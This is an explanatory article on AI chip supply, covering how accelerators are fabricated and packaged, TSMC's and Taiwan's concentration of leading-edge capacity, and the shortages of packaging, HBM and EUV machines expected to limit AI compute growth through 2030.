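# AI chip supply shocks and AI progress: shortages, concentrated fabrication and the risk to Taiwan's factories

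## How AI chips are made and who makes them

An AI accelerator, or AI chip, is a processor for the kind of arithmetic that AI models need. Nvidia's GPUs, Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium are the best-known examples. AI companies install hundreds of thousands of them in data centres to supply the computing power, or compute, for training, studying and running models. The five largest designers had shipped about 20 million of these chips by the end of 2025, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026) by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks the inputs to AI.

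Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) fabricates nearly all AI chips, mostly in Taiwan. The island lies in an earthquake zone, imports almost all its fuel and faces a territorial claim from China. An interruption there would cut the supply of new compute worldwide and probably slow AI progress, since growth in compute has been one of the main sources of that progress. The size of the slowdown would depend first on how the chips are made and whether anyone else could make them.

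### From design to data centre

Nvidia's B200, a GPU released in 2024, is a typical example of how AI chips are made. Nvidia designs the chip, mainly in California, and owns no chip factory. The design takes roughly two to three years, and the engineers rely on specialised software, a market in which three suppliers hold a 74% share. Google and Amazon also design their own accelerators, with help from chip-design firms such as Broadcom and Marvell. The finished design is a set of files, which mask makers use to produce the stencils for each layer of the circuit.

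The files go to a foundry, a company that makes chips designed by other firms. TSMC is the largest. In its chip factories, called fabs, machines build the circuit in layers on a wafer, a silicon disc 30 centimetres across. They coat the wafer with a light-sensitive film, project the pattern of a mask onto it, and then etch material away or deposit more. They repeat this cycle, for about a thousand steps in total. The finest layers need extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines, which weigh about 165 tons each and come only from ASML in the Netherlands.

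Each generation of this technology is called a process node and is named with a number of nanometres, such as 5 nm, 3 nm or 2 nm. Smaller numbers mean more advanced nodes, but they no longer match any particular dimension on the chip. The B200 uses TSMC's 4 nm process, a variant of 5 nm, and the newest accelerators use 3 nm. A wafer spends roughly three to four months in the fab. Epoch AI estimates that a finished 4 nm wafer is worth about $18,500. It holds dozens of usable dies, the rectangles of silicon that do the computing.

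Three other companies make high-bandwidth memory (HBM), which consists of stacked memory dies that let an accelerator fetch data much faster than ordinary memory would. SK Hynix and Samsung make it in South Korea. Micron, an American company, has memory fabs in Taiwan, Japan and the United States. It takes about half a year to turn the first wafer into a finished stack.

Advanced packaging joins logic dies and memory. TSMC's version, CoWoS (chip on wafer on substrate), places them side by side on a thin base with very dense wiring, then mounts the assembly on a larger, board-like substrate. Packaging failures are expensive because they can ruin good dies and memory. Epoch AI assumes that an accelerator ships about eight weeks after it enters packaging and about ten weeks after its logic wafer leaves the fab. Including the time in the fab, it takes about six months to turn a blank wafer into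 a finished accelerator.

Contract manufacturers, most of them Taiwanese (chiefly Foxconn, Quanta and Wistron), then mount the accelerators on boards and fit the boards into racks with ordinary processors, network equipment and cooling. They do this in Taiwan, Mexico, the United States and elsewhere, which usually adds some weeks and occasionally a few months. The data centre takes one to three years to build, but its owner normally starts long before the chips arrive. According to customs-based estimates in Epoch AI's *AI chips*, 72% of AI compute since 2022 has gone to the United States and about 10% to China.

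### How concentrated each step is

The usual measure of market concentration is the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of firms' market shares in per cent. A monopoly scores 10,000 (100²), and a market of a hundred equal firms scores 100. American competition authorities regard a market above 1,800 as highly concentrated. In *Artificial Intelligence*, an economist's survey of the whole AI supply chain, Akimitsu (2026) computes the index step by step.

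HBM makes a convenient worked case, since three firms hold the entire market. The leader has about 57%. If the other two have 22% and 21%, the index is

57² + 22² + 21² = 3,249 + 484 + 441 = 4,174,

which is Akimitsu's figure. Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal-sized firms that would produce the same score, here 2.4. So a market with three suppliers behaves, on this measure, like one with fewer than two and a half.

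TSMC took a record 72.5% of all foundry revenue in the second quarter of 2026, according to figures from TrendForce, a market research firm in Taipei, reported in Focus Taiwan's *TSMC's market share hits record 72.5% in Q2* (2026). Samsung came second with 5.9% and China's SMIC third with 5.4%, according to *2026年第二季全球前十大晶圆代工产值环比增长11.5%再创新高* (2026), from the Chinese financial site 金融界. These shares cover every kind of chip that foundries make, including cheap ones made on old equipment, and TSMC's lead is wider at the nodes that accelerators need.

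| Step | Largest supplier | Share | Herfindahl index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator design | Nvidia (US) | over 66% of AI compute in use | at least 4,350 |
| Logic at 5 nm and below | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% of capacity | at least 8,100 |
| All foundry work | TSMC (Taiwan) | 72.5% of revenue | about 5,350 |
| HBM | SK Hynix (South Korea) | about 57% | 4,174 |
| Advanced packaging (CoWoS) | TSMC (Taiwan) | about 90% | 8,100 |
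| EUV machines | ASML (Netherlands) | 100% | 10,000 |
| Cloud computing, for comparison | three US firms together | 63% | 1,410 |

The indices for HBM, packaging, EUV machines and cloud computing come from Akimitsu. The others are calculated from the market shares. Where only the leader's share is known, the square of that share gives a minimum for the index.

Nvidia's share is the least certain entry. Akimitsu cites analysts who give it 86% of accelerators, while Epoch AI gives it 66% of computing power at the end of 2025. The gap probably arises because counts of market sales tend to miss the chips that Google and Amazon build for their own data centres. Supply of those chips is growing quickly. Epoch AI estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's shipments of Google's TPUs doubled between the second and third quarters of 2026, to the equivalent of 2 million H100s, Nvidia's flagship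 chip of 2022. Which company leads makes little difference to the supply risk, because Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD all rely on TSMC to make their chips. Only Huawei, with roughly 6% of the chips in 2025, depends on a separate Chinese supply chain.

A high index shows that buyers lack alternative suppliers, but it is a poor guide to how soon a halt in supply would affect them. ASML has the maximum score, yet if it halted operations, chipmakers could keep using every installed EUV machine at least until spare parts and servicing ran short. The halt would first stop them from expanding production. A halt in packaging would affect buyers within weeks. The index also counts firms without regard to where their plants are. It is lower when there are two rivals, even if they share an industrial park and one earthquake could stop both, and it treats a single firm as a monopoly even if it has plants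 on two continents.

Price is also a poor measure of the danger. Akimitsu starts from the standard economic result that if an input accounts for a fraction θ of a product's cost, a 1% rise in the input's price raises the product's cost by θ per cent. A 4 nm wafer costs $18,500 and yields dozens of dies, so the silicon in an accelerator costs a few hundred dollars. The H100, made on a process from the same family, cost $34,000 at its release. If TSMC doubled its wafer prices, that would add one or two per cent to the accelerator's price. But without the wafer, the accelerator can't be made at all, whatever buyers offer. Akimitsu makes this argument about minerals such as gallium, and it also applies to logic wafers. It fits HBM less well, because memory is the most expensive component of an AI chip and a rise in its price does increase what the buyer pays.

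### Taiwan's share of leading-edge chips

Many accounts put Taiwan's share of leading-edge logic chips at 92%. Akimitsu repeats the number and credits it to a 2021 source, from before TSMC began production in Arizona. TSMC's first fab there now makes 4 nm chips.

Taiwan has an estimated four-fifths or a little more of the world's capacity to make chips at 5 nm and below. Epoch AI estimates that TSMC has between 85% and 95% of this capacity, and TSMC produced about 976,000 such wafers in the last quarter of 2025, or 325,000 a month. When TSMC announced its Arizona fab in 2020, it planned for 20,000 wafers a month, about 6% of that total. Subtracting 6% of TSMC's share leaves Taiwan with about 85% of world capacity, or 80% to 89% across Epoch's range. If Arizona makes twice the planned amount, the central estimate drops to 79%. TSMC's first revenue from 2 nm chips, in the second quarter of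 2026, came from fabs in Taiwan, which points to a higher share for Taiwan. Even so, the "over 90%" given by the research firm SemiAnalysis looks slightly high for these nodes.

Some estimates of Taiwan's share are much lower, mostly because they define "advanced" more loosely. TrendForce, which includes processes back to about 16 nm, put the share at 71% in 2021, according to Evertiq (2025). OECD's *The chip landscape* counts all logic below 20 nm. In September 2025 it reported monthly capacity of 1.55 million wafers in Taiwan, 0.84 million in the United States and 0.39 million in China, measured in the older 20-centimetre wafers. That gives Taiwan 56% of the three leaders' total and somewhat less of the world's. Much of the American capacity belongs to Intel, which uses it for its own processors, and a 14 nm line can't make dies for a company that needs them at 3 nm.

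Forecasts for 2030 use the looser definition. In early 2025, TrendForce expected Taiwan's share to fall to 58% and the United States' share to reach 22%. By December, it had revised those figures to 55% and 28%, according to SemiMedia's *Global chip capacity shifts as U.S. advanced node share seen reaching 28%* (2025). TSMC has since added to its American investment plans, most recently with another $100 billion in December 2026 (Deutscher, 2026, *TSMC to invest $100B more in US chip infrastructure*).

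AI chips fabricated in Arizona still depend on Taiwan for packaging. TSMC expected to begin work on its first advanced packaging plant in Arizona only in 2026, according to the Hong Kong newspaper The Standard. Taiwan's share of finished AI accelerators is therefore higher than its share of wafers.

### Why so few firms remain

The most obvious barrier is the cost of a fab. Before the latest addition, TSMC's plan for Arizona came to $165 billion for six fabs, packaging plants and a research centre, or more than $20 billion a fab. Construction takes two to four years and sometimes longer, so the owner has to commit the money well before it knows what demand will be. Of the 48 fabs in the OECD's data that can make logic below 20 nm, 96% make nothing else, so a company that misjudges the market cannot easily fill such a plant with other work.

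Samsung and Intel both have EUV machines and large budgets, but both trail TSMC badly as foundries, partly because of yield, the fraction of dies on a wafer that work. If defects fall at random with a density of D per square centimetre, the chance that a die of area A has none is about e^(−AD). A phone processor covers about 1 square centimetre, so 90% of dies are free of defects at 0.1 defects per square centimetre and 82% at 0.2. An AI accelerator's die covers about 8 square centimetres, and the same change cuts the defect-free fraction from 45% to 20%. Designers rescue many flawed dies by switching off the faulty parts, so the real losses are smaller. Even so, a foundry with a slightly higher defect density than TSMC's can compete for phone chips but not for accelerators.

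Yield improves with practice. Engineers trace defects to particular machines and steps, and the more wafers they run, the more defects they find. The foundry with the most customers therefore learns fastest, which brings it more customers. Much of what engineers learn is habit and judgement built up over years of running the same equipment, and no manual contains all of it. SemiAnalysis counts over 83,000 employees at TSMC, 87% of whom work in Taiwan. This knowledge can be transferred to other places, given time and enough experienced staff. TSMC expects yields in Arizona to be comparable to those in Taiwan, which is some evidence that the work can be done elsewhere. It is weaker evidence that a rival could do it, because TSMC was passing knowledge between its own factories.

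Chip designers are also slow to switch foundries. Each foundry has its own design rules, and a designer commits to a foundry two or three years before the chip goes on sale. Moving a finished design to another foundry requires a new physical layout, new masks and a new round of testing. This is typically more than a year's work, and few companies will pay for it only as a precaution.

Slumps have cut the number of significant memory makers from more than 20 in the 1990s to three. CNAS's *American AI Companies Can't Get Enough Chips* (2026), a study from a Washington think tank, describes the cycle: high prices attract investment, the new fabs open together a few years later, prices collapse, and the weakest producers go bankrupt. The survivors remember these slumps and expand cautiously. TSMC is cautious too, and its chief executive, C. C. Wei, has said he is "very nervous" about whether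 AI demand is real. TSMC and the big memory makers spent less on new capacity in 2023 and 2024 than in 2022, even as AI companies were ordering more chips than ever.

### Where TSMC's plants lie

TSMC's advanced plants in Taiwan are spread along about 250 kilometres of the west coast, from Longtan in the north to Kaohsiung in the south.

| Place, from north to south | Main advanced fabs | Advanced packaging |
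|---|---|---|
| Longtan (Taoyuan) | none | yes |
| Hsinchu | 2 nm; also headquarters and research | small |
| Zhunan (Miaoli) | none | yes |
| Taichung | 7 nm | yes |
| Chiayi | none | yes, still expanding |
| Tainan | 5 nm (including 4 nm) and 3 nm | yes |
| Kaohsiung | 2 nm | none |

Packaging is fairly spread out, so losing one site would leave several others. Logic fabrication is more concentrated. Today's leading accelerators all use dies from the 5 nm or 3 nm families, and TSMC makes nearly all of those dies at one complex in the science park at Tainan. The 2 nm fabs at Hsinchu and Kaohsiung will reduce dependence on that complex as designers move to the newer node, but they are also in Taiwan. Taiwan's economy minister said in July 2026 that TSMC had announced 16 more fabs and packaging plants on the island (Focus Taiwan, *U.S. unlikely to match TSMC's Taiwan production capacity*,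 2026).

The distance between these sites protects against local accidents but does little against events that affect the whole island, because the sites all depend on one electricity grid and the same few ports.

### Chronic shortage and supply shock

In a chronic chip shortage, output keeps growing but demand grows faster. A supply shock is a sudden fall in output or deliveries.

AI chips have been in chronic shortage since 2023. TSMC's chief executive, C. C. Wei, said in November 2025 that demand for the company's advanced chips was about three times what it could make. Yet Epoch AI found that the total computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Companies cope with the shortage by raising prices, limiting customers' use, training smaller models and keeping old servers running. High prices also encourage investment in new fabs, which tends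 to ease a shortage, though slowly. AI progress since 2023 already reflects the shortage, so anyone extrapolating from those years should not subtract its effect a second time.

Nothing in that record is comparable to the loss of Taiwan's output. Installed chips would keep running after such a shock, so AI services would stay available, but the growth in AI compute would stop. That growth has been fast. Sales double every nine months, so about half of all the AI compute ever sold is less than nine months old. Higher prices could not bring replacement chips within the year, because the fabs to make them take several years to build.

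How soon buyers noticed a disruption would depend on which stage of production stopped. If TSMC stopped starting new wafers but finished those already in production, deliveries would continue for about six months. If its fabs also lost the wafers in production, the finished wafers waiting for packaging would last about ten weeks. Buyers would notice a stop at the packaging plants even sooner, because partly packaged chips could not be completed.

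Whether AI companies could protect themselves by outbidding other buyers also depends on which stage of production is disrupted. Epoch AI estimates that in 2025 the four largest accelerator designers used over 90% of the world's CoWoS packaging and HBM but only about 12% of its advanced logic. If half of all advanced logic capacity had been lost that year, accelerator makers could in principle have kept up production by outbidding phone and laptop makers for wafers, if contracts allowed. Outbidding would have helped little if half the packaging capacity had been lost, because almost no one else was using it. AI companies now have less room to gain logic capacity this way, because AI chips take up much of the 3 nm lines and, as CNAS notes, their production is reaching the limit of TSMC's total capacity on some of those lines.

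## What has limited AI chip output since 2023 and what may limit it by 2030

Every accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and advanced packaging, so the scarcest of these limits how many accelerators the industry can make. Packaging was the scarcest until early 2025, and then HBM was. In 2026 TSMC also ran short of 3 nm wafers and of clean rooms, the dust-free halls where it makes chips. By the end of the decade, the limit may be the number of EUV machines that ASML can build.

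In 2024, Epoch AI studied whether AI training runs could keep growing until 2030. It expected electric power and chip production to be the tightest constraints, with packaging and HBM limiting chip production more than wafers. AI chips used only a small share of the world's advanced wafers in 2024 and 2025, but that changed quickly in 2026.

### How Epoch AI measures the use of each component

TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, and chip designers rarely publish how many accelerators they sell, so Epoch AI estimates both supply and demand. It estimates the number of chips sold by dividing a designer's revenue by estimated selling prices. It then multiplies that number by the amount of each input per chip, such as die area or gigabytes of memory, and adjusts for faulty parts and for growth in Nvidia's and AMD's inventories. Finally, it divides the result by an estimate of world supply.

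TSMC makes the parts months before the chip ships, so Epoch AI compares the chips shipped in 2025 with the packaging capacity of a year that began around November 2024 and the logic wafers of a year that began around September 2024. Analysts put packaging capacity at 35,000 to 40,000 wafers a month at the end of 2024 and 65,000 to 75,000 a year later. To estimate the total for the year, Epoch AI assumes capacity grew linearly between those two points and adds up the monthly figures.

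| Component | World supply for chips shipped in 2025 | Share used by Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| CoWoS packaging | 580,000 to 625,000 wafers | over 90% |
| HBM | about $31.6 billion | over 90% |
| Logic at 3 to 5 nm | 3.2 to 3.5 million wafers | about 12% |

These shares imply that the four designers used about 400,000 logic wafers and well over 500,000 packaging wafers. They needed more packaging wafers because the base of an accelerator holds the memory stacks as well as the logic dies, so it takes up more wafer area than the logic dies alone.

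Most of the inputs are estimates, so Epoch AI gives each one a range and repeats the calculation many times with random values from those ranges. The calculation probably understates use by Google and Amazon because it leaves out the parts they hold in stock, but no plausible error would close the gap between 12% and 90%.

AI chip designers would buy most of the HBM and CoWoS supply even in a glut, because both have few uses outside AI. Their high share of purchases therefore doesn't prove that a component is scarce. It is a better guide to how much more supply they could win from other buyers. Evidence of scarcity has to come from prices, order books and suppliers' statements about their capacity.

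### From packaging to memory

At the end of 2023, TSMC could package only about 13,000 to 16,000 CoWoS wafers a month. A year later it had more than doubled that capacity, but the four designers still took nearly all of it, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). TSMC nearly doubled capacity again in 2025, and the designers' share fell to between 80% and 85%. Packaging has since become tight again, and in July 2026 C. C. Wei said "it limits my customers' growth", according to TSMC's *Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026).

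The designers' share of HBM jumped in the first quarter of 2025 and kept rising. Part of the jump came from the US ban on HBM sales to China, which removed competing buyers and would have raised the designers' share even if memory had not become scarcer. The rest came from the designers building more chips and putting more memory in each. Nvidia's B300 has 288 gigabytes of HBM, about twice as much as its earlier H200.

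Order books are clearer evidence that memory was scarce. By May 2026, Epoch AI reported that all three HBM makers had effectively sold out and expected the bottleneck to last through 2027. Large customers had reportedly offered to pay for new production lines at SK Hynix and for the EUV machines in them.

The four designers' spending on chip components rose from $22 billion in 2024 to $52 billion in 2025, and high-bandwidth memory accounted for about $20 billion of the increase. Epoch AI estimates that memory's share of component costs rose from 52% in early 2024 to 63% in late 2025, while the share for logic dies stayed at 13% to 14%.

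### AI's share of advanced wafers

SemiAnalysis estimates that AI takes just under 60% of TSMC's 3 nm output in 2026 and will take 86% in 2027, according to The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Epoch AI's much lower figure of 12% covers different production lines and different years.

Epoch AI counts all wafers from 3 nm to 5 nm. In 2025 Nvidia's accelerators used a 4 nm process, and Apple took most of the 3 nm output for its own products. During 2026 Nvidia's new Rubin chips, Google's latest TPUs, Amazon's Trainium3 and AMD's MI350X all came to depend on 3 nm. SemiAnalysis also counts "AI-related" wafers, which probably include some of the ordinary processors and network chips that work alongside accelerators, whereas Epoch AI counts only the accelerators.

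AI's share of all advanced wafers can be roughly estimated from TSMC's accounts. In the second quarter of 2026, 3 nm chips brought in 30% of its wafer revenue, the 5 nm family 33% and 2 nm chips 3%, so 3 nm earned 45% of the revenue from these advanced nodes (30 ÷ 66). If AI took 60% of 3 nm output, that was about 27% of the advanced total by value, and slightly less by number of wafers, because 3 nm wafers cost more than 5 nm wafers. Nvidia's Blackwell chips, such as the B200, still used 4 nm wafers, which belong to the 5 nm family. Adding them suggests that AI took perhaps a third of all advanced wafers in 2026, compared with an eighth in 2025.

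As AI companies use more of a production line, they can gain less by displacing its other customers. If their share is *s*, taking over the whole line would multiply their supply by 1/*s*. That is a factor of about eight at Epoch AI's 12%, and 1.7 at 60%. At 86%, SemiAnalysis's figure for 2027, AI companies could gain at most another 16% from the 3 nm lines this way, and any further growth would have to come from new capacity.

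To add capacity, TSMC is building three more 3 nm fabs, in Taiwan, Arizona and Japan, and converting 5 nm equipment to 3 nm work. It also sends some 3 nm wafers to other fabs for particular layers. This allows use of the 3 nm lines to exceed 100% of their capacity, which SemiAnalysis expected to happen in late 2026. SemiAnalysis still thought TSMC would fall short of demand for at least two more years, mainly because new clean rooms take a long time to build and equip.

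### What the general memory shortage shows

The companies that make HBM also make most of the world's DRAM, the working memory in phones and computers, and the two products compete for wafers. A gigabyte of HBM takes about three times as much wafer capacity as a gigabyte of standard DRAM, and the next generation, HBM4, may take nearly four times as much. If a manufacturer moves 10% of its DRAM wafers to HBM, it loses 10% of its DRAM output and gains only about a third as many gigabytes of HBM.

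Such shifts have helped make all memory scarce. ASML's chief executive, Christophe Fouquet, said in July 2026 that supply problems were pushing up prices of both HBM and ordinary DRAM, according to Benzinga's *ASML Holding Q2 2026 Earnings Call* (2026). Phone and laptop makers then had to charge more or accept lower margins, and their sales weakened. In the second quarter of 2026, TSMC's revenue from smartphone chips fell 4% from the quarter before, while revenue from high-performance computing, which includes AI chips, rose 20%.

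AI companies outbid phone makers for memory, which weakened phone sales and freed 3 nm logic wafers for AI chips. SemiAnalysis calculated that moving a quarter of the smartphone industry's 3 nm wafers to accelerators would yield about 700,000 more Rubin chips or 1.5 million more of Google's TPUs.

The episode is good evidence that AI companies can win supply from other industries when the same factories can serve both. But this took many months, and much of the extra HBM displaced a larger amount of ordinary memory. Price also matters less at TSMC than in the memory market. Wei has ruled out suddenly raising prices four- or fivefold because, he says, customers could not survive it. TSMC decides how to divide scarce wafers, so a buyer can't secure them just by outbidding its rivals.

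In an early 2026 interview, *Deep dive on the 3 big bottlenecks to scaling AI compute*, SemiAnalysis founder Dylan Patel said that Nvidia secured most of the 3 nm supply because it placed large, non-cancellable orders well before Google and Amazon did. When Google later asked for more, he said, TSMC could offer only 5% to 10% extra for 2026. TSMC also preferred to give wafers to makers of ordinary server processors because it expected steadier demand from them. In a sudden shortage, existing contracts and TSMC's preferences would probably matter as much as how much a buyer could pay.

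### Supply at the end of 2026

Chip output was still growing quickly at the end of 2026. TSMC reported record earnings for the third quarter and forecast that revenue would rise a further 15% in the fourth, which would bring growth for the year to 44% in dollars (Chen, 2026, *TSMC's chipmaking edge strengthens C.C. Wei's hand*). Epoch AI also estimates that the computing power of Broadcom's TPU shipments doubled in a single quarter.

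Demand was growing faster. In September, TSMC was short of 3 nm wafers, 2 nm wafers and CoWoS packaging (Chen, 2026, *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight*). In late November, it still said its advanced capacity fell short of demand (DIGITIMES, 2026, *台積電喊話穩住AI供應鏈信心 先進半導體製程產能持續供不應求*).

Memory makers were earning even more from the shortage than TSMC. In July Wei said he was jealous of one memory company's gross margin (the share of revenue left after production costs), which was 86%, compared with TSMC's 67.7%. Memory makers were signing long-term agreements with customers and ordering equipment to expand. ASML expected its sales of machines for memory production to grow by more than 75% in 2026, three times as fast as its sales of machines for advanced logic. The new memory fabs will open in phases over several years, so these orders will add little to supply in 2027.

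TechSpot's *TSMC's CEO jokes that chip shortage is the fault of ASML* (2026) reports that Wei broke ground on another fab in Arizona in early December and told customers, "I don't have any more wafers to share with you". He blamed the equipment makers in the audience for delivering too few machines, naming the heads of ASML, Applied Materials and Lam Research. But in July, TSMC had told investors that it foresaw no bottlenecks in its expansion plans.

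Wei was joking, and a company with frustrated customers has a reason to blame its suppliers, but ASML had already said much the same about itself. In July its finance chief called the planned output for 2027 a fair balance of supply and demand. But by October the company expected to fall short of demand in both 2027 and 2028 (Euronews, *ASML posts record sales and warns it can’t keep up*, 2026) and was looking for ways to expand beyond its announced plans (Evertiq, *ASML expects demand to outstrip supply in 2027 and 2028*, 2026). Some customers were already trying to place orders for 2030 (Shilov, *ASML reports record quarter, vows to expand capacity*, 2026).

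### Patel's estimate of the EUV limit

Patel predicted in early 2026 that ASML would become the main limit on AI compute by 2028 or 2029. He estimated the maximum chip output in gigawatts, meaning the power capacity of the data centres the chips would fill.

One gigawatt of Nvidia's Rubin systems takes about 55,000 wafers of 3 nm logic, 6,000 wafers of 5 nm logic and 170,000 wafers of DRAM, most of it for HBM. An EUV machine prints one layer of a wafer at a time, and a 3 nm wafer has about 20 EUV layers. The 3 nm wafers alone therefore need

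55,000 × 20 = 1.1 million exposures.

The memory and the 5 nm wafers bring the total to about 2 million, which implies roughly five EUV layers on each memory wafer. Patel assumes that a machine exposes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90% of the time. In a year it makes

75 × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 exposures,

so a gigawatt of chips takes the annual work of about 3.4 machines, which he rounds to 3.5.

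Chipmakers had 250 to 300 EUV machines at the start of 2026. Patel expected ASML to ship about 70 that year and 80 the next, rising to about 100 in 2030. That would bring the total to around 700 machines, enough for

700 ÷ 3.5 = 200 gigawatts of chips a year.

The 200-gigawatt figure is a ceiling because it assumes that every machine in the world makes AI chips. If half of them made chips for phones, laptops and other products, the limit would be 100 gigawatts. For comparison, Patel expected the United States to add about 20 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in 2026. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has spoken of building a gigawatt a week by 2030, which would use about a quarter of the 200 gigawatts.

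SemiAnalysis sells data on chip production and data centres, so it has a commercial interest in persuading people that such data matters. When the interviewer asked how many gigawatts Google would have by the end of 2027, Patel replied, "Buy my data." Outsiders can't easily check his figures for how many wafers a gigawatt requires, but they can check his arithmetic and compare his forecast of ASML's shipments with ASML's own plans.

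### How firm the limit is

The machines' speed looks like the most doubtful input. According to a report summarised by TrendForce, ASML's current model handles roughly 220 wafers an hour, almost three times Patel's figure. At that speed, 700 machines could support about 600 gigawatts a year.

TSMC's output suggests that Patel is closer. TSMC made about 3 million of the advanced wafers in Epoch AI's count for 2025. If each had 20 EUV layers, they would need 60 million exposures. At 220 wafers an hour, about 35 machines could do this, which seems too few given that TSMC makes about 90% of the world's advanced logic and chipmakers own at least 250 machines. At 75 an hour, TSMC would need about 100 machines, a much more believable share. Rated speeds usually assume a lower dose of light than fabs use, and many machines in service are older and slower than the current model.

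ASML has raised the power of its light source from 600 to 1,000 watts in a pre-production system, which it expects to increase its machines' rated speed by half, to 330 wafers an hour. But according to Heise's *EUV Lithography*, the technology should be ready for mass production only by 2030, too late to equip most of the machines then in use. Smaller improvements will arrive sooner. ASML plans to ship 30% more machines in 2027 than in 2026, and it says their combined wafer capacity will be about 45% higher because the newer models are faster. It also sells upgrades for machines that chipmakers already own. Patel said he left such gains out for simplicity.

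ASML is also expanding faster than Patel expected. ASML (2026) announced in July that it planned to build about 65 of its standard EUV machines in 2026 and 30% more in 2027, and was studying another 30% increase for 2028. Output would then reach about 85 machines in 2027 and 110 in 2028, passing Patel's figure for 2030 two years early. Fouquet said the company could do this in its existing clean rooms.

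The table shows how much these changes would matter. Its figures for 2029 and 2030 are assumptions, because ASML has announced no plans for those years.

| Case | Machines by 2030 | Ceiling, if AI gets them all |
|---|---|---|
| Patel's estimate | 700 | 200 GW a year |
| ASML reaches 110 a year in 2028 and stays there | about 755 | about 215 GW |
| ASML keeps growing by 30% a year | about 865 | about 250 GW |
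| The same, with machines 20% faster on average | about 865 | about 300 GW |

Even if ASML expanded production rapidly, the 2030 ceiling would rise by only about a quarter, because most of the extra machines would arrive near the end of the period. Expanding even faster would be hard. Each machine contains about 18 near-perfect mirrors from the German company Zeiss, where Patel thinks fewer than a thousand specialists make them. The light source comes from San Diego and another major part from Connecticut. ASML assembles each machine in the Netherlands, tests it, takes it apart, flies it to the customer and reassembles it, which takes many months.

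Chipmakers could also turn to older nodes that don't need EUV. TSMC still has a lot of 7 nm capacity, and older lithography machines can print those chips by exposing the same layer several times. Dwarkesh Patel, the interviewer, pointed out that Nvidia's 7 nm A100 from 2020 does about a third as many 16-bit operations per second as a much newer 4 nm chip. If the performance loss is only threefold, old fabs could add a great deal of compute.

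Dylan Patel replied that raw speed understates the loss from using older nodes. A large AI model runs on many chips at once, and data moves tens of times faster within a chip than between chips. Older nodes fit less computing power on each chip, so more data has to travel between chips. In one test, Blackwell systems ran two Chinese models, DeepSeek and Kimi K2.5, about 20 times as fast as systems built on Nvidia's previous generation, Hopper.

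That comparison is weaker support than it seems because Hopper and Blackwell use the same process family, as Patel noted. The gap came from better chip design and networking, and engineers could apply some of those improvements to a new 7 nm chip. Patel accepted that older nodes might come back into use if compute became valuable enough. Chips made on them would use more electricity for the same work, and making their HBM would still require EUV machines. Older nodes could therefore ease the limit but wouldn't remove it.

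Past predictions of bottlenecks are another reason for caution. Packaging seemed a severe limit in 2023, but TSMC then expanded its capacity almost fivefold in two years. Developers who couldn't get enough power from the grid installed gas turbines beside their data centres. The packaging shortage is also attracting other suppliers. Intel offers a rival technology, EMIB, which Wei welcomed because it would let TSMC sell more wafers, and outside packaging firms are expanding too, according to Wang (2026), in *TSMC's CoWoS capacity remains 'extremely tight' as OSAT partners ramp expansion*.

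Patel answers that packaging plants and power supplies are much simpler to build than chip fabs or EUV machines. Amazon has built a data centre in eight months, while a fab takes two to three years, and EUV machines have only one supplier. In late 2026, ASML ran short of capacity for 2027 even earlier than Patel had predicted, which supports him on timing. His ceiling of 200 gigawatts is less certain, and 200 to 300 gigawatts is a more reasonable range.

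A limit in that range would probably slow the growth of compute without stopping it. If the United States gets about 72% of new AI compute, as it has since 2022, its 20 gigawatts in 2026 imply about 28 gigawatts worldwide. Reaching 200 gigawatts in 2030 would mean growth of 64% a year. Compute would grow faster than power because each generation of chips does more work per watt. But to match the recent growth of 2.5-fold a year, work per watt would have to rise by about half every year, or by almost 40% with a ceiling of 300 gigawatts. Both calculations assume that no chip production capacity goes to phones or laptops.

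### Why suppliers build too little

Suppliers could have avoided part of the shortage by investing earlier. TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, but in July 2026 the company raised its budget for the year from $52–56 billion to $60–64 billion.

The delay stems partly from past gluts and partly from uncertainty about orders. In a shortage, each customer orders enough chips for the business it expects to win from rivals, so total orders exceed what the market can use. Wei told investors that he believed each customer was telling him the truth, but "all the truth together is not a truth". TSMC therefore plans for less than customers request, and it checks the progress of their data centres to make sure its chips won't sit in storage.

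Patel describes a supply chain in which AI companies say how much they need, Nvidia plans for a little less, and firms further up the chain plan for less again, in some cases only half. The companies that make mirrors and lasers for ASML's machines are furthest from the final demand and slowest to expand. Patel also says ASML has charged much less than chipmakers would pay, so prices have done little to speed up investment in producing its machines.

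TSMC loses little by delaying new fabs while its customers have nowhere else to go. An order it can't fill this year will probably still be there next year, whereas an empty fab loses money from the day it opens. Gokul Hariharan, an analyst at JPMorgan, suggested to Wei that a long shortage was bad for TSMC because it encouraged competitors. Wei said that TSMC always took competition into account, but he had argued earlier in the same call that moving to another foundry takes about five years. That delay protects TSMC from competitors and gives it less reason to build ahead of demand.

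A company deciding to expand also has to guess demand years ahead. Wei said it now takes five to seven years to develop a new process node, build the capacity and bring it to full production. Planning for the fabs that will make 1.4 nm chips in 2028 began before ChatGPT was released or soon after.

### Longer lead times and slower growth

Yafah Edelman and Anson Ho of Epoch AI argued in 2025 that lead times would slow the growth of compute even if no component reached a hard limit. Investors don't know how profitable the next generation of AI will be, so they increase spending in steps and wait for the results of one step before paying for a much larger one. Each step takes longer than the last. Small steps are quick because a company can rent existing chips or fill an existing data centre, but larger ones require new data centres, then new power plants, and eventually new fabs and more machines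 to equip them.

Suppose that each step multiplies compute by ten and that investors wait for one step to finish before starting the next. If a step takes two years, compute grows about 3.2-fold a year (the square root of ten). With three-year steps, growth falls to 2.2-fold a year, and with four-year steps to 1.8-fold, even if investors stay just as enthusiastic.

Long lead times slow expansion most when investors wait to see how one expansion turns out before funding the next, and in 2026 many did not wait. Nvidia had about $90 billion of long-term supply contracts and was negotiating three-year deals with memory makers, according to Patel. Chipmakers had ordered nearly all the EUV machines that ASML planned to build in 2027.

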